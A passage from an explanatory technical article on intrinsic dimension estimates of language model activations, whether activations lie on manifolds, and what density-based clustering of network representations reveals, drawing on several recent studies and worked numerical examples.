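Several checks connect the main peak with what the networks have learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each text collection, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew over the course of training. The peak was also higher in larger models, but it grew by less than the number of coordinates did. Passages of 128 tokens gave much the same results as passages of 20.

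Near the peak, a simple classifier also has more difficulty recovering a passage's length from the activations, while its accuracy at detecting swapped words or an out-of-place noun or verb is at or near its highest. A passage's nearest neighbours at the peak are often distant from it in the first layer. Valeriani and colleagues had instead found the most meaningful neighbours in the valley, where the dimension is low. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disagreement arises partly because the earlier study averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sequence.

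Pythia and OPT had the highest peaks in intrinsic dimension. Nielsen and colleagues measured more strongly skewed neighbour counts in these models than in OLMo or Llama, as one would expect if intrinsic dimension drives hubness. The comparison is loose because those counts come from the last layer.

### Current estimates

*Geometry of Decision Making* covers the most models, 28 in all, on ten sets of multiple-choice questions about topics such as news, film reviews and school subjects. It reports estimates of about 5 to 38 dimensions.

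The paper distinguishes between measuring the residual stream and measuring the outputs of the MLP, the part of each transformer layer that processes each token separately. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its results. The dimension of the MLP outputs clearly rises to a peak and then falls across the layers. The residual stream changes more smoothly from layer to layer, but Cheng and colleagues still found distinct peaks in its dimension.

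The number of coordinates has little influence on these estimates. For the MLP outputs of the last layer, the estimated dimension across nine of the question sets ranges from 13.5 to 19.0 in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 coordinates, and from 12.6 to 26.3 in Llama 2 13B, which has 5,120. The choice of questions matters more. In Mistral 7B, the estimate is 15.9 for humanities questions and 27.7 for questions about cause and effect. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally lowers the dimension of the last layer.

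In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) took about 1,800 vectors per layer from randomly chosen Wikipedia passages, using every token instead of one per text. In six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, the TwoNN estimate peaked in the middle layers at between 19.2 and 22.1. The smallest GPT-2, with 768 coordinates, had the lowest peak, and Pythia-1B, with 2,048, had the highest. Mabrok left out the embedding layer, where the Levina–Bickel estimates were inflated.

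| Source | Networks | Coordinates | Points per estimate | Estimator | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 5 language models | 4,096 | 10,000 last tokens | GRIDE | on the order of 10, highest in the middle layers |
| *Geometry of Decision Making* | 28 language models | mostly 768 to 4,096 | 872 to 7,600 last tokens | Levina–Bickel, TwoNN, GRIDE | about 5 to 38 |
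| Mabrok | 6 language models | 768 to 2,048 | about 1,800 tokens | TwoNN | peaks of 19.2 to 22.1 |
| Mabrok | the same 6 | 768 to 2,048 | the same tokens | Levina–Bickel | peaks of 23.1 to 29.8, falling to 11.2 to 17.4 in the last layer |

In Mabrok's data, the Levina–Bickel peaks are 20% to 39% higher than the TwoNN peaks for the same model. Mabrok attributes the difference to a known bias of the Levina–Bickel estimator in small samples.

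Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found the opposite profile, with the dimension falling in the middle layers. They recorded the last-position vector at successive steps as a model, usually from the Qwen3 family, wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. Their data therefore contain many points from the same solution, whereas Cheng and colleagues took a single point from each passage. The two studies also used different models and estimators, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the profile.

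### Evidence from known variables

Researchers can also start from a variable they already understand and look for its shape in the activations. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and those for the months lie around another. They also showed that changing a day's position on the circle changes a model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

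Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested a shape predicted by theory. They generated sequences of letters with hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between a few hidden states and emit a letter at each step. Someone who sees only the letters can't know the current state but can calculate the probability of each state, and these probabilities together are called the belief state. With three hidden states, any two probabilities determine the third because all three add up to 1, so every belief state is a point in a triangle. Often the belief states that can actually occur form an intricate pattern inside the triangle.

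Balcells and colleagues gave six language models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 such processes. They used linear regression to predict the belief state from the activations at positions after 15,000, where the models' predictions had settled. In the best layer, the activations accounted for 83% to 99% of the variance in the belief state, depending on the model and the process.

Each regression used 1,000 positions for fitting and another 4,000 for testing. The separate test is essential because Qwen3.5-9B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, and a regression with more coordinates than examples can fit almost anything. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the positions, the test score became very low. When they moved the activations to the location of the correct belief state, the models' predictions stayed about as good as before, but moving them to the location of an unrelated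 one made the predictions much worse.

These are strong results about particular variables, but they do not show that the whole cloud of activations has few dimensions. The regression score measures how much of the belief state's variance the activations account for, and even when that score is high, the belief state could account for only a tiny share of the activations' variance.

For example, if we replaced two of the 4,096 independent coordinates in the earlier Gaussian cloud with the cosine and sine of an angle, a regression on the activations could recover the angle perfectly, and a plot of those two coordinates would show a circle. But the circle would contribute only 2 to the average squared distance of 8,190 between points, so the nearest neighbours would depend almost entirely on the other 4,094 coordinates.

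Finding more circles doesn't establish a low dimension either. If activations were built from circles in separate planes, with all the angles varying independently, the cloud would have one intrinsic dimension per circle, so 20 circles would give 20 dimensions and 1,000 would give 1,000. Distinguishing these cases requires a measurement on the complete vectors, so the defence of nearest-neighbour methods depends on TwoNN and similar estimators.

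### What 20 dimensions would mean for neighbours

A dimension of 20 is tiny next to 4,096, but neighbours in a 20-dimensional space are already hard to separate by distance. Under the assumption behind TwoNN, the average logarithm of $r_k/r_1$ is

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac{1}{k-1}\right).$$

The typical ratios that follow from this do not depend on the number of points:

| Intrinsic dimension | Second neighbour ÷ first | Tenth ÷ first | Hundredth ÷ first |
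|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| 38 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| 4,096 | 1.0002 | 1.0007 | 1.0013 |

In 20 dimensions, changing one distance by about 5% is typically enough to swap a point's first and second neighbours, and the distances to its 100 nearest neighbours all lie within a 30% band. In 4,096 dimensions, changes of about 0.1% could reorder all 100.

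Neighbours are farther away when there are fewer points. In the evenly filled 20-dimensional ball considered earlier, the hundredth-nearest neighbour of the centre was 63% of the way to the edge with a million points. With 10,000 points it is 79% of the way, and even the nearest neighbour is 63% of the way.

Nearest neighbours would still be clearly closer than the average point. In a Gaussian cloud of 10,000 points with variance 1 in each of 20 directions, the nearest neighbour of a typical point is about 3.2 units away and the average point is about 6.3 units away, a relative contrast of about 2. The contrast is 1.45 with 50 directions and about 1.04 with 4,096. A 20-dimensional surface that curves through many more directions could have a lower contrast than the flat Gaussian cloud.

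A dimension of 20 helps density estimation much less, because by Silverman's standard it still requires 19 trillion points. Density estimates also depend on the choice of dimension estimator. For OPT-1.3B, Mabrok's peak dimension is 20.9 with TwoNN and 29.1 with Levina–Bickel. If point A's hundredth-nearest neighbour is 1.3 times as far away as point B's, the estimated density around B is about 240 times that around A using the TwoNN figure, and about 2,070 times using the Levina–Bickel figure.

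## Do the dimension estimates show that activations lie on a manifold?

Dimension estimates do not show that activations lie on a manifold. Estimates between 5 and 40 show that activations don't vary equally in thousands of independent directions, but points that don't lie on a low-dimensional manifold can produce the same estimates. TwoNN, Levina–Bickel and GRIDE all assume that the points come from a manifold with locally constant density, and they return a dimension for almost any set of points.

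### Finite samples

Estimates from finite samples are usually too low, and the shortfall grows with the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer drew samples of 5,000 random points from balls of known dimension and applied TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator. Both estimates fell further below the true dimension as it rose. When they kept the true dimension at 50 and added coordinates, the estimates hardly changed, so the shortfall depends on the intrinsic dimension rather than the ambient one.

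*Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) describes a test of dimension estimators on the set of joint positions that let a robot arm satisfy a constraint. The true dimension of this set is known from the arm's mechanics. Neighbour-based estimators, including TwoNN, were right only when that dimension was low.

The cause is the assumption of constant density. In many dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away, so the ball that reaches it extends past the edge of the data or into sparser regions. The number of points then grows more slowly with the radius than the formula expects. An approximate calculation for Gaussian clouds of 10,000 points gives:

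| Gaussian cloud | True dimension | TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 equal directions | 20 | about 17 |
| 50 equal directions | 50 | about 34 |
| 4,096 equal directions | 4,096 | about 400 |
| 4,096 directions with variances 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on | 4,096 | about 18 |

With a million points, the estimate for 4,096 equal directions would rise only to about 500. Still, an estimate of 400 is far above any that researchers have reported for language models, so the published estimates rule out activations with thousands of equal, independent directions.

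The estimates don't rule out the last cloud in the table, which fills all 4,096 dimensions. That cloud is so narrow in most directions, compared with the distance to the nearest neighbour, that those directions hardly affect the ratios. A larger sample brings neighbours closer, so more directions affect the ratios and the estimate rises, reaching about 28 with a million points. On a 20-dimensional manifold, the estimate would instead settle near 20 as the sample grew.

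For nearest-neighbour methods, this cloud is nearly as easy as an 18-dimensional manifold. The usual defence of these methods therefore holds even if the manifold hypothesis is false, provided most of the variance lies in a small number of directions or some other structure in the data keeps the dimension low at the neighbourhood scale.

In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out that a finite data set has no intrinsic dimension, because a one-dimensional curve with enough twists can pass through all its points. Only the set the points come from has a dimension, and to estimate it, an analyst has to assume a limit on how sharply that set bends.

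Estimating a manifold's dimension is much easier if its curvature is bounded. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) cites a 2019 proof by Kim and colleagues that, under this condition, the best possible estimator's chance of choosing the wrong dimension falls exponentially with the sample size. But the proof assumes that the data lie on a manifold, so it can't establish that activations do.

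### The Eckmann–Ruelle limit

In 1992, the mathematical physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle gave a simple limit on how high a correlation dimension a sample can reveal. To compute the correlation dimension, an analyst finds the share C(r) of all pairs of points that lie closer together than r, and plots log C(r) against log r. On a d-dimensional manifold, C(r) grows like $r^d$ when r is small, so the slope of the plot there is d.

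A sample of N points has about N²/2 pairs. If R is the width of the data, about $(N^2/2)(r/R)^d$ of those pairs are closer than r. The analyst needs at least one such pair to see anything at that distance, which limits the dimension to roughly

$$d_{\max} \approx \frac{2\log N}{\log(R/r)}.$$

A convincing straight line should cover at least a tenfold range of distances. The largest dimension that can be measured from N points is then 2 log₁₀ N, or 8 for 10,000 points. A sample of that size from a 20-dimensional manifold has almost no pairs at a tenth of the data's width, so a slope of 20 can't be measured over that range.

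TwoNN has no such ceiling, as its estimate of 400 in the table shows. It doesn't need a tenfold range, because it compares two distances that differ by only about 5% in 20 dimensions.

The dimension estimate is the slope of log neighbour count against log distance, measured at just one scale. With 10,000 points in 20 dimensions, even the closest pair is about 40% of the data's width apart, so the analyst can't check whether the slope stays at 20 at much shorter distances, as it would on a manifold. Reducing that distance to 10% of the width would take about ten billion points.

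Changing k doesn't widen the range of distances by much. Cheng and colleagues found that their estimates barely moved when they halved or doubled k, which supports their choice of k. But in ten dimensions, halving k shortens the neighbourhood radius by only 7%. In 20 dimensions, even going from the second neighbour to the 128th lengthens it by only 23%. A plateau over such a narrow range is weak evidence for a manifold.

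### Estimates that are too high

Noise can push an estimate above the true dimension, so it is unsafe to treat estimates from noisy data as lower bounds, as researchers often do because of the downward bias. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a test with 500 points from spheres of one to eight dimensions, placed in a 32-dimensional space with noise of 0.05 in each coordinate. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of roughly 2 to 18. It gave 18.7 for the one-dimensional sphere, a circle.

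Noise can account for this result. On a circle of radius 1, 500 points are spaced about 0.013 apart, but the noise alone puts any two points about 0.4 apart. A point's nearest neighbours are therefore those with similar noise, and the noise varies in all 32 dimensions. The paper also attributes the result to the small sample and the curvature of the spheres. It treats all its dimension estimates for network activations as unreliable and draws no conclusions from them.

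Regular spacing can also inflate an estimate. *IdEst* (2026) describes a test with points spaced evenly along a helix, which is one-dimensional. The TwoNN estimate grew without limit as the number of points increased, because each point has a neighbour on either side at almost the same distance, like the corners of the rough square in the first example.

Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, show that this can happen inside a network. They studied small networks that learn to add numbers on a clock with p hours. In the exact solution, rotations of the space carry the vector for any hour to the vector for any other, so every vector has the same ratio r₂/r₁. That ratio is exactly 1, which makes TwoNN divide by zero.

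Adding noise made the estimate finite but not meaningful, because it varied in inverse proportion to the noise level over a thirtyfold range. With the same noise added, points from a continuous torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) gave a stable estimate near 2. For a trained network with p = 47, TwoNN estimated 68 dimensions for vectors with only 64 coordinates.

This matters for studies of known variables, such as the day of the week. An analyst who averages the activations for each day has only seven points. If those points lie evenly around a circle, TwoNN will not estimate the circle's dimension as one.

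### Can a layer raise the dimension?

Schulte and Rügamer make a more fundamental objection, arguing that the rise in estimated dimension over a network's early layers can't be a rise in intrinsic dimension, because a layer can't increase intrinsic dimension.

Suppose that a layer f can move points apart, but never to more than L times their original distance. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz. A ball of radius ρ around an input x then lands inside a ball of radius Lρ around f(x), so the second ball holds at least as large a share of the data:

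$$\nu\big(B(f(x),L\rho)\big) \ge \mu\big(B(x,\rho)\big),$$

where μ and ν give the shares before and after the layer. To get from shares to pointwise dimensions, take logarithms and divide by the logarithm of the radius Lρ, which is negative for small ρ and so reverses the inequality:

$$\frac{\log \nu(B(f(x),L\rho))}{\log \rho+\log L} \le \frac{\log \mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log \rho+\log L}.$$

As ρ shrinks to zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity while log L stays fixed, so log L becomes negligible relative to log ρ. The dimension after the layer is therefore at most the dimension before it.

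Most components of modern networks are Lipschitz, including linear layers, the usual activation functions and normalisation. Standard self-attention, which updates each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, is Lipschitz only if its inputs are bounded. The theorem doesn't cover discontinuous steps such as top-k gating, which keeps only the k highest-scoring options.

The estimates do not match the theorem's prediction. Schulte and Rügamer applied GRIDE to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, and the estimated dimension rose in the early layers of all three. It also rose in ResNet-34, an image network, when they estimated each category of picture separately. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms, since a consistent downward bias couldn't make a flat or falling dimension appear to rise.

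For text, they go further and prove that the intrinsic dimension is exactly zero in every layer. The vocabulary is finite and so is every prompt, so all possible prompts can be put in one numbered list. Any prompt that can occur has some fixed positive probability c. A ball of any radius r around that prompt's vector holds at least a share c of the data, and log c divided by log r goes to zero as r shrinks.

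They don't extend this to images, because the light in a scene varies continuously, whereas there is no continuum between one word and the next. A computer can store only finitely many images of a given size, but they regard that as a limit of the recording.

### What the estimates measure instead

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of the rise and found that the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts in the early layers of the three language models. Adding the same amount to two distances brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimate. The number of coordinates can't be responsible, because it is 4,096 in every layer. The average cosine similarity also changed little from layer to layer, staying around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia.

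The vectors did become longer in later layers, but length alone can't explain the result either, because multiplying all distances by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged. The cloud must have expanded more in some directions than in others.

Their best match was the entropy of the variance. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance in direction i, the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

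The entropy is low when a few directions hold most of the variance and high when many directions share it. Its exponential is an effective number of directions, much like the participation ratio, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the fraction of variance along direction $i$. The entropy rose in the early layers and fell in later ones, as the estimated dimension did, and the two measures matched similarly in the image networks.

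Only the shapes of the plotted curves match, and the two quantities can differ greatly, as they do for the earlier curve of cosines and sines. The match therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the entropy profile explains why the estimates rise.

### Why the theorem leaves room for a real change

The proof applies to balls whose radius shrinks to zero, but a point's nearest neighbours are some distance away. At that distance, stretching can make existing directions of variation detectable.

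If 10,000 points are drawn at random from a strip 1 unit long and 0.00001 units wide, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 0.00005 units away. This is five times the width of the strip, so TwoNN gives a dimension close to 1. If a linear layer then multiplies the width by 100,000, the strip becomes a square and TwoNN gives about 2. The pointwise dimension is 2 before and after the layer, so the theorem holds. But the layer still matters for neighbour analysis, because points that were in a line now surround each other.

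In the proof, log L drops out only because log ρ becomes far larger in magnitude, which doesn't happen at realistic distances. In the earlier example of a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1 with 10,000 points, the centre's nearest neighbour is 0.63 away, so log ρ is −0.46, while a tenfold stretch has a log L of 2.3.

The zero-dimension result for text has the same limitation. It describes balls so small that a single prompt accounts for nearly all the probability inside, while a neighbour analysis has to compare different prompts. The result shows that the limit in the definition of dimension is the wrong quantity for text, and that a larger sample would not reveal "the true dimension of a language model's activations".

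A rise in the estimates can therefore mean that the activations vary in more directions at the distance of their nearest neighbours, but it can't mean that a layer has created new degrees of freedom or moved the activations onto a higher-dimensional manifold. Cheng and colleagues' controls support the first reading, because the peak in the middle layers was absent from untrained models and disappeared when they shuffled the words.

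The estimates are also useful for judging a neighbour analysis at the same scale, whether or not the activations lie on a manifold. If GRIDE gives a dimension of 20 at the k an analyst plans to use, the number of neighbours doubles when the radius grows by about 3.5%. This growth rate may not hold at shorter distances or in a larger sample.

### Repeated words change the estimate

Marco Baroni and Iuri Macocco, who worked with Cheng on the original profiles, have since cited Schulte and Rügamer's argument without disputing it. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, raise the further problem that the estimate depends on how often the same words recur in the data.

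Osman and colleagues first compared nouns and prepositions. In Qwen3-8B, with 10,000 samples of each and k = 128, nouns had a higher estimated dimension in nearly every layer. This doesn't show that nouns have richer meanings, because the noun samples contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition samples only about 43. When the researchers used 25 different words of each kind, with 400 samples per word, prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

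To find out why, they built eleven sets of 10,000 Wikipedia extracts. Each extract ended in a noun, and the number of different final nouns per set ranged from 1 to 10,000. They took the activation vector of that final noun from every layer.

Vectors of the same word in different contexts tend to lie close together. With N samples and n different words, each word has m = N/n samples, so a point has at most m − 1 neighbours that are the same word. GRIDE compares the distances to two neighbours, and in this study k is the rank of the farther one and k/2 that of the nearer. What it measures depends on m:

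| Samples per word | Neighbours that GRIDE compares | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|
| more than k | both can be the same word | how one word varies between contexts |
| between k/2 and k | the nearer can be the same word, the farther cannot | a mixture |
| k/2 or fewer | both are other words | how different words are arranged |

The switch therefore begins at n = N/k different words. With 10,000 samples and k = 128, that is 78 words, and the switch is complete at 156. The formula has no fitted constants and correctly predicted the switch at all six values of k from 16 to 512. It also held in seven other models, with the Levina–Bickel estimator, and when the final words included verbs and adjectives.

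The number of samples per word explains the reversal. In the first comparison, nouns averaged about four samples each, so GRIDE measured how different nouns are arranged. Prepositions averaged about 230, so it mostly measured how a single preposition varies between contexts. With 400 samples per word, it measured variation between contexts for both.

The number of different final words affects the estimate even when two data sets are both below or both above N/k. Below N/k, adding words lowered the estimate because each word then had fewer samples. Above N/k, adding words raised the estimate until it levelled off. An analyst comparing two kinds of text therefore needs to match the number of different final words as well as the number of samples.

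The explanation depends on how tightly each word's vectors cluster, which varies by layer. In the early and middle layers, almost all of a vector's m − 1 nearest neighbours came from the same word. In the last layers, the share fell to between 20% and 40% for the most varied sets, still far more than expected by chance.

The peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the switch, so it isn't an artefact of repeated words. At the switch, a second, sharper peak appeared near the output, which Osman and colleagues consider an artefact. They did not test whether the same mechanism caused the late peaks that Cheng and colleagues reported. It might have contributed, because ordinary passages end in some tokens far more often than others. If 500 of 10,000 passages end in "the", the 64 nearest neighbours of one of them can all end in "the" too, while the neighbours of a passage that ends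 in a rare word must include passages that end in other words.

Carefully matched comparisons can still be informative. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared simple and complex constructions in six language models. Sentences with one clause nested inside another, for example, had higher dimension estimates than sentences whose clauses follow one another. Such a comparison doesn't require either set to lie on a manifold, but it is reliable only to the extent that the sets are matched on everything else that affects neighbours.

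### A direct test on token embeddings

The studies so far either assume a manifold or don't rely on one. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the hypothesis directly in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, using the input embeddings of four language models. These are the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token in its vocabulary before the first layer.

One test of the manifold hypothesis started from the number of other tokens within a distance r of each token. The logarithm of this number was plotted against log r. On a d-dimensional manifold, the plot is a straight line with slope d at short range. The hypothesis was rejected at a token if the slope changed significantly (p < 0.001).

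They also tested the looser fibre bundle hypothesis, which allows a surface to have some thickness. A long, narrow strip is two-dimensional at distances smaller than its width and one-dimensional at larger distances, so its slope falls from 2 to 1. In a fibre bundle, the slope can only fall as the radius grows, so they rejected the hypothesis where the slope rose significantly. They ran this second test separately at smaller and larger radii.

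| Model | Tokens | 0.1% of tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting a fibre bundle (smaller, larger radius) | Median dimension (smaller, larger radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 50 | 68 | 12, 7 | 389, 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 32 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096, 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 32 | 40 | 1, 2 | 48, 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 50 | 54 | 0, 0 | 108, 5 |

A test with a threshold of 0.001 would reject about 0.1% of tokens by chance even if every neighbourhood were regular, and the observed counts are only slightly higher. Robinson and colleagues describe their p-values as accounting for multiple testing, but if the correction does not cover the whole vocabulary, chance could explain most of the rejections.

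Chance is unlikely to explain all of the irregular tokens, because the smallest p-value in each model stays below 0.01 even after multiplication by the number of tokens. In principle, one irregular point is enough to rule out a manifold, because a manifold has to be regular everywhere. The irregular tokens include words with more than one role, such as "monitor" in Mistral, which can be a noun or a verb. Robinson and colleagues suggest that multiple meanings may cause some of the irregularities.

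The slope can also change when the points do lie on a manifold. A Gaussian cloud fills a flat space, which is a manifold, but its slope falls as the radius grows because the ball reaches sparser regions. Around a point on the outskirts, the slope can rise as the ball reaches the dense middle. The theorem behind the test specifies the slopes only for small radii, and tokens may be too sparse to measure slopes at those radii.

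The test is also valid only at distances below the manifold's reach, which limits how sharply the surface can bend and how close its folds can come. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that a manifold with a smaller reach could still fit the data. Such a manifold would have to be highly curved and so would be much less useful to an analyst.

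The differences in dimension may be more informative than the rejections. A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but at smaller radii a quarter of Mistral's tokens had a local dimension of 9 or less and another quarter had 220 or more. Some of this spread must be sampling error, and Llemma's median of 4,096 looks like an upper limit rather than a measurement, since it equals the number of coordinates. But the median fell sharply from smaller to larger radii in all four models, so no single dimension describes these embeddings.

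These results describe input embeddings, which are weights and are the same for a token in every context. They don't measure activations in later layers. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities persist into the output of a "generic" transformer if the analyst collects enough output tokens. For Mistral, with a context of 4,096 tokens and a dimension of 48, that means at least 97 output tokens. In mathematics, "generic" means that exceptions are rare among all possible transformers, but training could still produce one. Finding out whether a trained model's activations have such irregularities, and how many, requires testing the activations themselves.

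### Several manifolds instead of one

Data can also lie on several separate manifolds. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence from a 2023 study of common image data sets by Brown and colleagues. Each class of images, such as pictures of the same digit, appeared to occupy its own connected region, separate from those of other classes. The estimated dimension also varied from class to class.

The evidence concerns the images, not the activations they produce. If activations have the same structure, a single dimension estimate for the whole data set is an average that may not fit any part of it. For example, if half the points lie on a 5-dimensional manifold and half on a 20-dimensional one, TwoNN averages the log ratios and returns 8, and a density estimate that used 8 as its exponent would have the wrong exponent at every point.

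Estimating the dimension within each class avoids that error if the classes are known. In clustering, the groups aren't known in advance, so the analyst can't use them to choose the exponent. Even with the correct exponent for each group, densities on manifolds of different dimension aren't comparable. Nearest-neighbour lists avoid both problems because they don't use an exponent. If the manifolds are far enough apart compared with the spacing of points within them, each point's neighbours come from its own manifold, whatever the dimensions are.

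## Does density-based clustering of activations find real groups?

Density-based clustering can find real groups in activations. Its clusters have matched image categories and exam subjects, even though the algorithm never used those labels. But it also misses groups that a network can clearly distinguish. A close match with labels is also weak evidence that the estimated densities are correct.

### How density-peak clustering works

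Most of this research uses the later version of density-peak clustering, which d'Errico and colleagues developed and which is often called advanced density peaks. In full, it has five steps:

1. Estimate the density at every point.
2. Find candidate peaks. A candidate is denser than all of its k neighbours and is not itself a neighbour of any denser point. The second condition matters because x can be one of y's neighbours without y being one of x's.
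3. Take the other points in order from densest to sparsest, and put each one in the same cluster as its nearest denser point.
4. Find the saddle between each pair of touching clusters. A point is on the border if its neighbourhood reaches into the other cluster and no member of its own cluster is closer to the point it reaches. The densest border point is the saddle.
5. Merge peaks that rise too little above their saddle, with the threshold set by Z, until every remaining peak passes.

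Points less dense than the lowest saddle form the halo, and their cluster assignments are unreliable. The rest are core points.

In the first example, with k = 2, A and E are the candidate peaks. No point's neighbourhood reaches the other group, so there is no saddle, and the algorithm returns the square and the triangle as separate clusters. With k = 3, it puts all seven points in one cluster. The third-nearest neighbours of E, F and G are in the square, at distances between 20 and 23, compared with 14 to 16 for the points in the square. E, F and G therefore have the lowest estimated densities, and each has a denser neighbour in the square, so they join its cluster. The algorithm can therefore miss a group with k or fewer members, however tight it is.

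It can also miss larger groups if the sample is too small. When d'Errico and colleagues cut the MNIST digits from 60,000 to 10,000, they lowered Z from 1.6 to 1.0 to keep the method sensitive. Agreement with the digit labels still fell from 0.84 to 0.76, mainly because more fours and nines shared clusters. On 9,684 protein sequences, the clusters matched the known families almost perfectly, with a score of 0.978. But one cluster combined two families, because the density estimates were so uncertain there that the algorithm treated the gap between the families as a statistical fluctuation.

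HDBSCAN, which Campello, Moulavi and Sander published in 2013, needs no estimate of the dimension. It replaces the distance between two points with the largest of three distances: the original one and each point's distance to its own kth nearest neighbour. This moves points in sparse regions away from all others. HDBSCAN then joins points in order of increasing distance to build a tree of groups, ignores groups below a minimum size, and keeps those whose members stay together over the widest range of scales. It labels the remaining points "noise". In high dimensions, where distances are nearly equal, groups may form and merge within a narrow range, and many points can end up as noise. An analyst who compares only the clustered points with known labels may then report high agreement for a small part of the data. Researchers often compress activations with UMAP before running HDBSCAN, but this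 compression can also change the groups.

### When peaks appear in image networks

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, used density peaks to follow 90,000 photographs through ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with 300 from each of 300 categories.

They compared the clusters with the categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of points are together in both groupings or apart in both. It is adjusted so that random clusters score about 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

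| Layer | Main density peaks | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input | two large peaks, roughly light and dark images | not useful for classification |
| 34 | one peak | none |
| 97 to 142 | two large peaks, mostly animals and mostly artefacts | rises to 0.22 for animals and artefacts |
| 145 to 148 | smaller peaks, such as insects, birds, ships and buildings | starts to rise for the 300 categories |
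| Output | peaks for individual categories | 0.55 for the 300 categories |

For two equal groups, a score of 0.22 means about 73% of images are in the correct group, compared with 50% by chance. The clustering therefore separates animals from artefacts, but only roughly.

Training rewards the network for separating categories, so the category peaks at the output are unsurprising. The arrangement of the peaks is more informative, because the training labels contain no information about which categories are related. When Doimo and colleagues joined peaks in order of saddle height, the resulting tree separated mammals from other animals, and similar dog breeds joined early. The network must have learned these relationships from the images.

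The single peak at layer 34 is harder to interpret. One image at that layer was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. Hubs like this were usually simple pictures, such as dots or blobs on plain backgrounds. A point can't be a peak if one of its neighbours is denser, and hubs near the middle of the data are usually among the densest points, so this one image could have prevented 84% of the images from being peaks, whether or not they formed groups. But the neighbour lists at that layer contained almost no information about categories, so the network may not have brought similar images together yet.

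The number of density peaks is a poor measure of what a network has learned. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025), a doctoral thesis written in 2022, reports that an untrained ResNet152 has roughly 50 to 100 peaks in the layers analysed. In the first two blocks of layers, it has more peaks than the trained network. Doimo attributes this to the untrained network's relatively low intrinsic dimension, because more peaks pass the statistical test when the dimension is low.

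The number of peaks also depends on the density estimator. At the input layer, Doimo found four peaks when k was fixed at 30, but 49 with PAk, most of which contained only a few images. PAk used much smaller neighbourhoods, averaging between 3 and 20 points, so it picked up smaller fluctuations in density.

Small errors in distance can also create or remove peaks in these layers, which typically have an intrinsic dimension between 10 and 100, according to Doimo. With k = 30 and Z = 1.6, a peak in 100 dimensions is kept if the 30th neighbour is only 1.2% farther away at the saddle than at the peak.

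### Groups that density peaks miss

A network can distinguish groups without leaving a region of low density between them. Doimo compared density peaks with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. In ResNet152, probe accuracy rose almost steadily through the layers, whereas the density peaks showed no agreement with the labels until late in the network. Density-peak clustering needs a region of lower density between two categories, while a probe can separate them even if the density is uniform across the boundary.

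Nearest neighbours also revealed groups that the density peaks did not. In Image GPT, which learns to generate images without category labels, 35% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours shared its category at about the 20th layer, compared with about 0.3% by chance. The adjusted Rand index between the density peaks and the categories was essentially zero in every layer.

Clusters can be meaningful even when the index is low. In the same model, most clusters of 100 to 3,000 images contained almost only animals or almost only objects. The index was low because the algorithm had split these broad groups into many clusters, and splitting a group lowers the index, as mixing groups does.

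In VGG19, another image classifier, two clusters appeared shortly before the end of the network. One had 29,480 images, 70% of them animals. The other had 42,225 images, 57% of them objects, barely above the roughly 55% in the whole data set. A pooling layer, which condenses neighbouring values into one, then moved the clusters closer together. Their members did not mix, but the algorithm merged them into a single cluster at Z = 1.6. An analyst who only counted peaks might have concluded that the network no longer separated the two groups.

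### Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to six language models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. It compared few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, with fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters through further training.

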